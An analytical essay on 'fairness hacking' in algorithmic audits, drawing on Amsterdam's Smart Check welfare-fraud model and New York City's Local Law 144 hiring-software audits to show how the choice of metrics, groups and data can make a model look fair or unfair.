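An honest analyst may also drop a metric because of its result, but only when the result exposes a defect in the metric. Average odds showed no bias in the simulated model that was right 95% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. An analyst who had planned to use average odds should abandon it on seeing this, but would have kept it if it had revealed the problem.

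Of the five signs, disclosure seems the most valuable. Outsiders can check it without knowing why or when the lender chose its metric, and it limits the damage if the lender fails on the other signs. A metric chosen late and for a bad reason does much less harm when the false positive rates are published beside it.

### Whether hacking requires intent

"Fairness hacking" can mean choosing a metric in order to make an unfair model appear fair, or choosing one that merely has that effect. Meding and Hagendorff use the term both ways. Their title calls fairness hacking a malicious practice, but they also apply the term to the COMPAS dispute without accusing either side of doing so on purpose.

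There is a good case for requiring a motive before calling an audit hacking. The word is an accusation, and it seems unjust to accuse an analyst who picked a standard metric in good faith. Every audit leaves something out, so if an incomplete audit that happens to mislead someone counted as hacking, nearly every auditor would be a hacker, and the word would no longer distinguish the two lenders with Model 1. The remedies also differ, because an analyst who made a mistake needs better training or software, while one who searched for a flattering number will misuse better software too.

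One argument for defining fairness hacking by its effect is that applicants and customers suffer the same harm whatever the analyst intended. Outsiders can also rarely prove a motive, and a company can arrange not to have one. For example, it might hire a contractor who always runs the same two tests, which the company knows its products always pass.

A market can produce the same pattern as fairness hacking even if no vendor hacks. Suppose 20 vendors sell equally unfair models that would each pass only one of four common metrics. Each vendor picks one metric at random, in advance, and tests only that one. On average, five vendors will pass and advertise the result, and the other 15 won't mention fairness in their advertising. Buyers will see five apparently fair models, much as if one vendor had tried all four metrics and reported the best. D-hacking and cherry-picking can also happen when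 a developer is trying to be fair.

The two definitions are useful for different purposes. A regulator deciding whether a company may publish a claim should judge the claim by its effect, asking whether informed readers would change their minds if they saw the other results that the analyst had or could easily have obtained. If the test covered only results the analyst had, a company could protect itself by not looking. Motive matters when someone wants to blame or punish a person. We treat false statements the same way, since a newspaper should correct an error whether or not the reporter lied.

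### Which metrics a report must include

Whether readers would change their minds depends on which results are relevant to fairness, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about this. If error rates are irrelevant, a company that omits them has hidden nothing important.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration could be a necessary condition of fairness. In his thought experiment, given here with simpler numbers, people each carry a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A program reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It treats everyone identically and uses the best possible information, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone. Hedden then divides the people into two rooms.

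| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 50 at 90%, 50 at 10% | 50 at 60%, 50 at 40% |
| Expected number of heads (base rate) | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, yet the program fails equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It satisfies only calibration, since coins marked 60% land heads 60% of the time wherever they are. If Hedden is right, a critic who publishes the false positive rates as proof of unfairness is misleading readers.

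But the argument helps companies less than it may seem to. In the example, the labels are true by assumption, whereas a lender's scores are estimates that may ignore most of what the lender knows. A lender that gives everyone in group B the group's average score is calibrated too. Hedden claims that calibration may be necessary for fairness, but that doesn't make it sufficient. A company that argues "our scores are calibrated, therefore our model is fair" would still be hacking. The example also undermines any defence based on predictive parity, because the program fails that criterion along with the rest.

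In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that error rates deserve attention. Predictive values bear on what a judge should believe about a defendant with a high score, but error rates bear on what the judge should do, which requires weighing the harm of detaining someone harmless against the harm of releasing someone dangerous. Hellman holds that unequal error rates suggest unfairness but do not prove it. A company that omits them therefore withholds relevant evidence, and a critic who presents them as conclusive claims too much.

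Hellman's position seems the better guide to what a report should include. Even in Hedden's example, the gap in error rates is useful because it shows that the labels are much less informative about the coins in Room B. Nothing can be done about that with coins, but a lender that saw the same pattern could look for better information about group B.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green (2022) argues that the fairness criteria seem impossible to reconcile only because analysts consider a single decision and take everything around it as given. An institution could instead reduce the inequalities that make base rates differ, or make the decision less harmful. For example, under Chouldechova's sentencing rule, a high-risk label added ten days in jail. If it added only two, the average gap in added jail time between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend would shrink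 from 2.2 days to 0.4, with no change in the error rates.

Green argues that people who call a gap unavoidable have usually treated as fixed something that a lender, court or legislature could change. This is a serious objection to that excuse, but not every narrow audit is a hack. An auditor who says "we compared error rates and did not ask whether the jail terms were justified" has misled nobody.

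Narayanan goes further and doubts that fairness is a property of algorithms at all. Fairness statistics describe only the algorithm, while the benefits and harms come from the whole organization that uses it. In an earlier book, Narayanan and two co-authors argued that these metrics are at best diagnostics that might alert someone to discrimination in the wider system, and that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy.

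Narayanan reports that vendors of hiring software have gained good publicity from bias audits, but knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its products predict job performance. Journalists at a Bavarian broadcaster found that one video-interview tool gave a much higher score to the same video after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. A tool that scored applicants at random would satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds. Its vendor could publish every group metric and still give a false impression, because the applicants' real complaint is that the test is worthless.

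If Narayanan is right, it is a mistake to call an algorithm fair even when every metric is favourable. Someone who reports only the reassuring diagnostics can still be accused of hacking, in a more modest sense, because that misleads people who rely on the diagnostics. Narayanan also doubts that experts can settle how large a gap is acceptable, because they can devise a definition of fairness to support almost any answer. In 2016, for example, journalists found that Amazon offered free same-day delivery in some neighbourhoods and not others, and that the share of white residents who could get it was more than double the share of Black residents. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how far Amazon should make up for residential segregation. So even if a company has good reasons to think a metric suits its use, the choice may not be the company's to make.

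### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model under close outside scrutiny. The city wanted software, instead of caseworkers, to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, so a mistaken investigation burdens the applicant. The city trained the model, Smart Check, on about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, which did not include nationality or gender, and flagged applications that scored above a cutoff.

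*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the investigative news organisation Lighthouse Reports, explains how the city defined fairness. The city chose to equalize the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It decided against comparing groups only among flagged applicants because it considered that approach too focused on the model's efficiency. The table shows the first version's results on four metrics.

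| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city's metric makes the model look fairer than the false positive rate does, which might raise suspicion. Non-citizens were 29% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged according to the city's metric, and 70% more likely according to the false positive rate. The two differ because the city's metric equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needed no investigation. The figures imply that this share was 53% for Dutch citizens and 40% for others. If the city had brought both groups to 13.7% on its own metric with these shares unchanged, the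 false positive rates would still have been 25.9% for citizens and 34.0% for non-citizens. A model that was fair by the city's definition would therefore have flagged innocent non-citizens more often than innocent citizens.

The City of Amsterdam's handbook gives a practical argument for the choice. The metric requires only the number of false positives and the size of the group, so an analyst doesn't need to know how many unflagged applications deserved investigation. It is less clear whether the choice came before the results. The city published the handbook in May 2022, the same month it tested the first model, and Lighthouse Reports gives reasons for the choice but no date. The handbook is also inconsistent about when to set the largest acceptable gap. Its step-by-step plan sets it before the analysis, but another passage has analysts agree on it with stakeholders after seeing the results.

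The city's next step is better evidence of good faith. When its chosen metric showed a bias, the city kept the metric, did not hide the result, and retrained the model after changing how much each past case counted. Cases that had deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the nationality was Western. For cases that had not deserved investigation, the city did the reverse. This weakened the link that the model could learn between a migration background and a suspicious application. Before the change, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Afterwards, the two groups were wrongly flagged at almost equal rates.

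The repair worsened disparities that the city's metric didn't measure. The gap between Dutch citizens and others, shown in the last row of the table, grew substantially. The disadvantage also grew for full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

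Even if base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates doesn't have to worsen the gap in predictive values or selection rates. A lender that went from Model 2 back to Model 1 would narrow the gaps in false positive rates and selection rates and keep predictive values equal. Lighthouse Reports is therefore wrong to describe the conflict between these metrics as mathematically guaranteed. Amsterdam may have had no model that would narrow one gap without widening another, but only a search for other models could have shown that.

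In early 2023 the project looked like a success. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry doesn't name the metric behind this claim.

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. The model was biased again, but now against women and Dutch citizens instead of men and non-citizens. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports suggests the cutoff was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

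Some of the reversal could have been due to chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap would have run from −0.3 to 6.9 percentage points, which includes zero. Staff wanted to test the model for about another year. The project's manager told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In effect, Amsterdam took on the burden of proving that the model was fair, as an equivalence test would require. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, announced the end of the pilot.

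Amsterdam's disclosure was unusually thorough. The city released its code, documentation and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals for eight demographic groupings. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to its knowledge. The journalists had to place some trust in the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but they saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the figures. But in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended, the model's entry in the public register still contained the claim of more equal treatment, though it listed the model as out of use.

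None of this answered the people who thought the city should not build such a model at all. The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Green and Narayanan raise objections of the same kind, and no result on the city's metric could have answered them.

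### Hacking by accusers

People who want to show that a model is biased can use fairness hacking as easily as vendors can. Using the figures for Smart Check's first version, an advocate for migrants could have accurately reported only that innocent non-citizens were 70% more likely to be flagged. A politician hostile to migrants could have reported, just as accurately, only that the flags were wrong more often for Dutch citizens, 39.6% of the time against 33.3%. Lighthouse Reports avoided this selective reporting by publishing both figures and the underlying counts.

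An accuser can also exaggerate a gap by changing what the ratio describes. Suppose a lender approves 98% of men and 96% of women. The impact ratio is 0.98, which passes any common threshold. But the lender refuses 4% of women and 2% of men, so a critic can say that women are twice as likely to be refused. Both figures are correct. If refusal is a disaster for the applicant, the critic's figure deserves attention, but readers also need to know that the difference affects two women in every hundred.

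Meding and Hagendorff see the same problem when someone declares an algorithm unfair on one metric without reporting the alternatives, which they say gives a distorted picture of the algorithm. This matters because accusations of discrimination are persuasive. Narayanan observes that scholars' long debate over whether unequal error rates mattered in the COMPAS case made little difference to public opinion.

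People who accuse an algorithm of unfairness should disclose all the tests they ran, just as a vendor should. A journalist who checks ten groups and finds a gap in one should also report the results for the other nine. It is reasonable to expect fewer tests from accusers, because the company has the model and all the data. An accuser who could obtain only selection rates can't be blamed for omitting error rates. The company can also answer a misleading accusation by publishing the missing figures, whereas outsiders may never learn what a company left out.

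The five signs apply to accusers with little change. The most revealing is whether they would have accepted the metric if it had shown the model to be fair. A campaigner might attack one bank for unequal approval rates and another, which has equal approval rates, for unequal default rates among its borrowers. The campaigner may have a consistent moral view that covers both cases, but should then be able to say what result would have counted as fair.

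Accusers can also mislead by leaving out the alternative to the model. When Amsterdam checked its caseworkers, it found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others. The same two groups fared worse in the Smart Check pilot. The city had little reason to keep a model that was no more effective than its staff. But an accuser who reported only the model's bias would have left readers thinking that ending the pilot had removed the bias, when the applications had gone back to the caseworkers.

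## What bias-audit rules fix in advance and what they leave open

Fairness hacking depends on the freedom to choose what to measure, so a law can prevent some of it by specifying what must be measured. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

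The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) fixes the metric. If the software selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor must compare the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and every combination of sex and race or ethnicity.

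| Comparison | Group with the lowest selection rate | Its impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | 0.98 |
| Race or ethnicity | Black applicants | 0.84 |
| Sex and race combined | Native American women | 0.79 |

The rule prevents an employer from publishing only the comparison by sex, which looks best. It also treats Black women as a separate group, which the trial court in the General Motors case refused to do in 1976. But it leaves many other choices to employers and auditors.

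| Choice | What the rule fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Impact ratios | Error rates, and whether the tool predicts job performance |
| Groups | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | Age and disability, and whether to leave out very small categories |
| Data | Records of the tool's past use, if there are enough | The period, the region and what counts as enough |
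| Level of aggregation | Results for each tool | Which employers and jobs to pool |
| Disclosure | Rates, ratios and numbers of applicants | Whether the employer's software falls under the law at all |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rule doesn't specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process.

The last row of the table matters most. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. The first gives its score a weight of 40%, and the CV and the interview 30% each. The second weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the software scores applicants the same way for both. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024),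 in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, some of whom knew how the city had drafted the law. They said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition.

The law also doesn't cover anything that happens before people apply. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer needs no audit for software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. If that software invites few women, an audit of the next stage could still produce an impact ratio of 1.

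### Small groups and missing applicants

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, describe this as consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection. In the department's example, the software selected seven of 17 Native American women, who are 0.7% of the applicants. The auditor could omit their ratio, and the lowest remaining one would be 0.81, for Black men, which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

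This loophole is limited, because the auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, from which a reader could calculate the missing ratio. That ratio would also mean little, since it would have been 0.90 if the software had selected one more woman.

The threshold is flawed because it is a percentage. In a pool of 500,000 applicants, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 9,000 people (1.8%), even though that is more than enough for a precise estimate. In the department's other example, which has 168 applicants, the auditor has to include four Native Hawaiian men because they are 2.4% of the total. Three of the four score above the median, so they tie with Hispanic men as the highest-scoring group, which the auditor compares every other group against.

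Comparing every group with the one that has the highest selection rate can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose a tool treats 14 groups of 50 people identically and selects half of all applicants on average. By chance, the highest selection rate will typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, for an impact ratio of 0.61. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that American practice had been to choose the protected group before looking at the data, and that the city's approach made the test statistically invalid. An employer with few applicants therefore has good reason to fear a bad result.

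Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave those applicants out of the calculations. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 83% reported missing data of this kind. In some audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers asked what would happen if everyone with missing data belonged to one group. Say a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants with missing data. The group's true selection rate then lies between:

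- s / (n + x), if the software rejected all the missing applicants
- (s + x) / (n + x), if it selected all of them.

In the department's example, the software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and 250 people had missing data. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 66%, depending on how many of the 250 were selected. Their impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, instead of the reported 0.84. On the same assumption, that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure was 28%.

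The department forbids auditors to fill the gaps by inferring people's race or sex. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that such inference happens anyway, often from names, and that one client with no data on gender assumed a 50/50 split. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a better remedy, which is to publish the selection rate of the people with missing data. If the software had selected 120 of the 250, the possible range for Black applicants would narrow to between 0.63 and 1.10.

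### Choosing the data

The scoring rate has a different problem, because few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 180 of them are men, women get interviews at 11% of the men's rate. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for a firm that sells audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that a test based on the median can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. An earlier draft of the rule compared average scores, which they think has the same weakness.

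Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same software. For example, an employer might have 200 applicants in each of two groups and select 50% of one and 25% of the other. If its data is pooled with data on 9,800 applicants per group from other firms, which selected 50% and 48%, the pooled impact ratio is 0.95, while the employer's own is 0.50. The employer may rely on the pooled figure as long as it contributed its data, even if the other firms were hiring for different kinds of jobs.

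Even with a single employer's records, the auditor has plenty of freedom to choose which ones to use. The department sets no specific requirement, though the summary should explain why if the records cover only a particular region or period. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

If there are too few records for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data instead. The phrase is confusing because significance describes a result, not a dataset. The department has set no standard for significance or for test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data. At least one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores are unrelated to race or sex, so any software would pass an audit that used enough of them.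 Another auditor's test data gave every group the same selection rate.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits a few months after enforcement began. The students found 18 audits, and only 13 employers had posted the notice that tells applicants about the software. The researchers call this "null compliance" and don't conclude that the other employers broke the law. An employer without an audit may use no such software or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, so outsiders can't count the employers that don't comply.

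Only nine of the 386 impact ratios published in 13 different reports were below 0.8. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which sounds much worse but is compatible with the first finding. With about 30 ratios in each report, nine low ones scattered at random would leave roughly half the reports with at least one. A vendor could then truthfully say that 98% of ratios passed, and a critic that half the reports contained a failure.

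Auditors didn't always follow even the parts of the rule that seem clear. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 when the comparison group is the one with the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mostly to different readings of which groups could be used for comparison. The choice of group can change the result considerably. If software selects 60% of Asian, 50% of white and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 against the Asian rate and 0.84 against the white rate.

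Readers often could not tell how much of an audit came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all posted results from the same analyses of HireVue's software. This may be legal, but readers learn little from it about how JetBlue treats applicants.

The published audits are probably also more favourable than the unpublished ones. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid to audit software covered by the law and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, although it may have stopped using the software. They put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination suit could cost much more. An employer with a bad result may therefore find it cheaper to break the disclosure rule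 than to give potential plaintiffs evidence.

Enforcement gave employers little reason to worry. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had checked 32 companies and found one problem. Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026) reports that state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The last two accounts come from firms that sell audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

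### The four-fifths rule and the "bottom line"

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer that finds a severe disparity may keep using the software, provided it publishes the figures and doesn't break other laws. Employers still pay close attention to the four-fifths threshold in federal guidelines, under which agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In nine of the interviews by Groves and colleagues, auditors described this threshold as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients.

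The four-fifths rule alone doesn't determine whether an employer has discriminated. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 can still defend its practice as necessary for the business. One above 0.8 can still lose because, as Black and colleagues note, the guidelines allow smaller differences to count if they are statistically significant. They also note that the Supreme Court has declined to set a fixed statistical threshold.

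A hiring process can also fail the rule even when every stage passes. Suppose an employer uses software to screen CVs, then a test, then an interview, and each stage passes with an impact ratio of 0.85. The ratios multiply, so the disadvantaged group is hired at only 61% of the other group's rate.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered the reverse case, in which one stage was unfair but the overall result was favourable. Connecticut required state employees to pass a written test to become permanent supervisors. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that this overall result, the "bottom line", answered the complaint.

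The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the law protects individuals, so the state could not make up for an unfair barrier against some Black employees by promoting others. The dissenters replied that the complaint itself relied on group statistics, so the employer should be able to answer with group statistics too. They have a fair point about the statistics, but the majority's rule protects better against fairness hacking. Without it, an employer could reject people with an invalid test and then correct the totals by selecting more people from the same group among those who passed.

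*Teal* supports auditing each tool separately, as New York does. The three-stage example shows why an auditor should also report the overall result.

### Should firms have to prove that their models are fair?

American courts have long worried about unreliable statistics, but mostly when plaintiffs present them. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff argues that a neutral-looking policy harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Black and colleagues describe several tests that the plaintiff's statistics must pass. They argue that a firm claiming its model is fair should face comparable scrutiny. The table applies their argument to a lender.

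| What courts ask of plaintiffs | What a lender that claims fairness could show |
|---|---|
| The comparison is with people in a similar position | The lender didn't choose comparison groups that hide a gap |
| The gap is large enough to matter | Any gap is too small to matter |
| Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap | There are enough data to rule out a large gap |
| The policy caused the gap | The result describes the model the lender actually uses, on the people it serves |

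Copying the plaintiff's test would go wrong in the third row, because a lender with little data could easily find no significant gap. The lender should have to pass an equivalence test instead. Black and colleagues also want checks that courts never developed for plaintiffs, such as whether the result holds when the population changes.

A plaintiff asks a court to hold someone liable, so it is reasonable to demand strong evidence. A lender that merely denies discriminating asks for nothing, which is a good reason not to make every defendant prove its innocence. But a lender that uses a claim of fairness to win customers or satisfy a regulator wants others to rely on its figures and has the data to test them, so it is reasonable to demand evidence from it too.

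Black and colleagues found little of this in the federal AI policies they reviewed, which included a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The policies called for fairness testing, and some called for repeating it after deployment. They also called for robust evidence that systems were safe and performed well, but not for robust evidence that they were fair.

Federal policy has since moved further away from their proposal. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring such cases themselves, but a federal agency is now less likely to find the evidence for them. As a result, it matters more whether an employer publishes its audit.

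### When testing earns a legal defence

New York's law gives employers nothing in return for publishing a bad result. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had offered a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for employers that disclose their figures. A safe harbour would encourage disclosure, but it could also encourage hacking. If a ratio of 0.8 qualified an employer for protection, one at 0.78 would have a strong reason to try another year's data, another pool or another auditor.

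A law can avoid this by rewarding the quality of the testing instead of the score. Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant when a worker sues over an automated system. The court can consider how good, how recent and how broad the testing was, what it found, and what the employer did about the findings. A good score from a narrow test should therefore count for little. The drawback is that an employer can't know in advance how much testing will be enough.

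Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, included a defence for companies that found a violation through testing or internal review, fixed it, and followed a recognised risk-management framework. This gives companies a reason to look for problems that a pass mark would discourage them from finding. In 2025, legislators postponed the date the law would take effect.

Other laws leave the testing to the company. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to notify people that they use it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps against them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as race for this purpose,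 which could reduce the problem of missing data. But the act specifies no fairness metric or acceptable gap, so the developer still makes the choices that matter most for fairness hacking. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for systems used in areas like hiring.

### Who chooses the auditor

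New York City requires auditors to be independent. They can't work for the employer or the vendor, hold a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the software. But the employer or vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor, and the city doesn't approve or license auditors. An auditor who often reports bad results may struggle to find clients. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

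Under the rule, employers also only have to publish their most recent audit. An employer that dislikes the result could apparently hire a second auditor and publish the new result instead. Gerchick and colleagues mention this risk of "opinion shopping" and recommend that employers send every audit to a public register and leave old ones online. When they searched, some employers or auditors had already replaced the 2023 audit with a newer one at the same web address.

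There is good evidence from pollution audits that changing who pays the auditor can help. In a field experiment in India, cited by Wright and colleagues, researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Hiring software may be harder to recheck than factory emissions, but a regulator that held the data could repeat an auditor's calculations in minutes.

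### Safeguards that apply to any audit

Black and colleagues propose that firms register their fairness tests in advance, which would stop a lender from choosing its metric, groups or test data after seeing the results. Registration costs little, but a lender usually has the data already, so it could try every metric in private and then register the most favorable one. They acknowledge that pre-registration has important limits outside experiments. Pre-registration works better when the test uses data that don't exist yet, such as next year's applicants. The argument for it draws on experience with p-hacking in science, and the New York studies did not test it on fairness audits.

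Rules could also require a firm to record every analysis it runs, which would expose a lender that tried 28 evaluations and published only one. This would burden firms more than registration, because lawyers will worry that each unfavourable result could become evidence in court. New York's experience suggests that the worry is serious, since some employers there wouldn't publish even one audit. As a compromise, the firm could publish only the planned results and the number of other analyses, and give the full record to the regulator, which would need staff who could interpret it.

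When a regulator sets the metric, firms can no longer switch between metrics to find a favourable one. Their results also become comparable. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits only because the law required the same basic figures from everyone. But if the regulator chooses a poor metric, every firm has to use it. A vendor whose software scores men and women equally around the median, for example, has no legal reason to check the top 10%. Firms may also do no more than the law requires. Nearly every audit covered only the required groups, and so left out age and disability. A regulator could make a poor metric less of a problem by also requiring the underlying counts at several cutoffs, from which critics could calculate other ratios.

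Checks after deployment prevent a firm from relying on a favourable test population or an old version of its model. Amsterdam discovered only in its pilot that Smart Check's bias had changed direction. New York requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to use data from the same period as before. A yearly check is useful only if it has to include new data. It also requires data on applicants' race and sex, which many will decline to give.

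Affected people can challenge choices that no statistic covers, such as which harms to count or whether to use the software at all. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients and their advocates got the city to drop age from its model, though they couldn't stop the project. New York relied mainly on informing applicants, which worked poorly. Wright and colleagues gave their students up to 30 minutes per employer to find an audit, and those who failed clicked through an average of 19 pages. Applicants who did find one had no general right to ask for a human decision instead of the software's, and they had no figures on whether human recruiters were any fairer.

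Applicants had little influence on the rule either. Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments in the final round of consultation. Thirteen came from civil society organisations, but unions and other labour groups were poorly represented. Only a few comments discussed in detail what the rule would mean for people looking for work. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the test of whether software "substantially assists" a decision, because employers could use it to exempt themselves. The city kept the test, which industry had supported.
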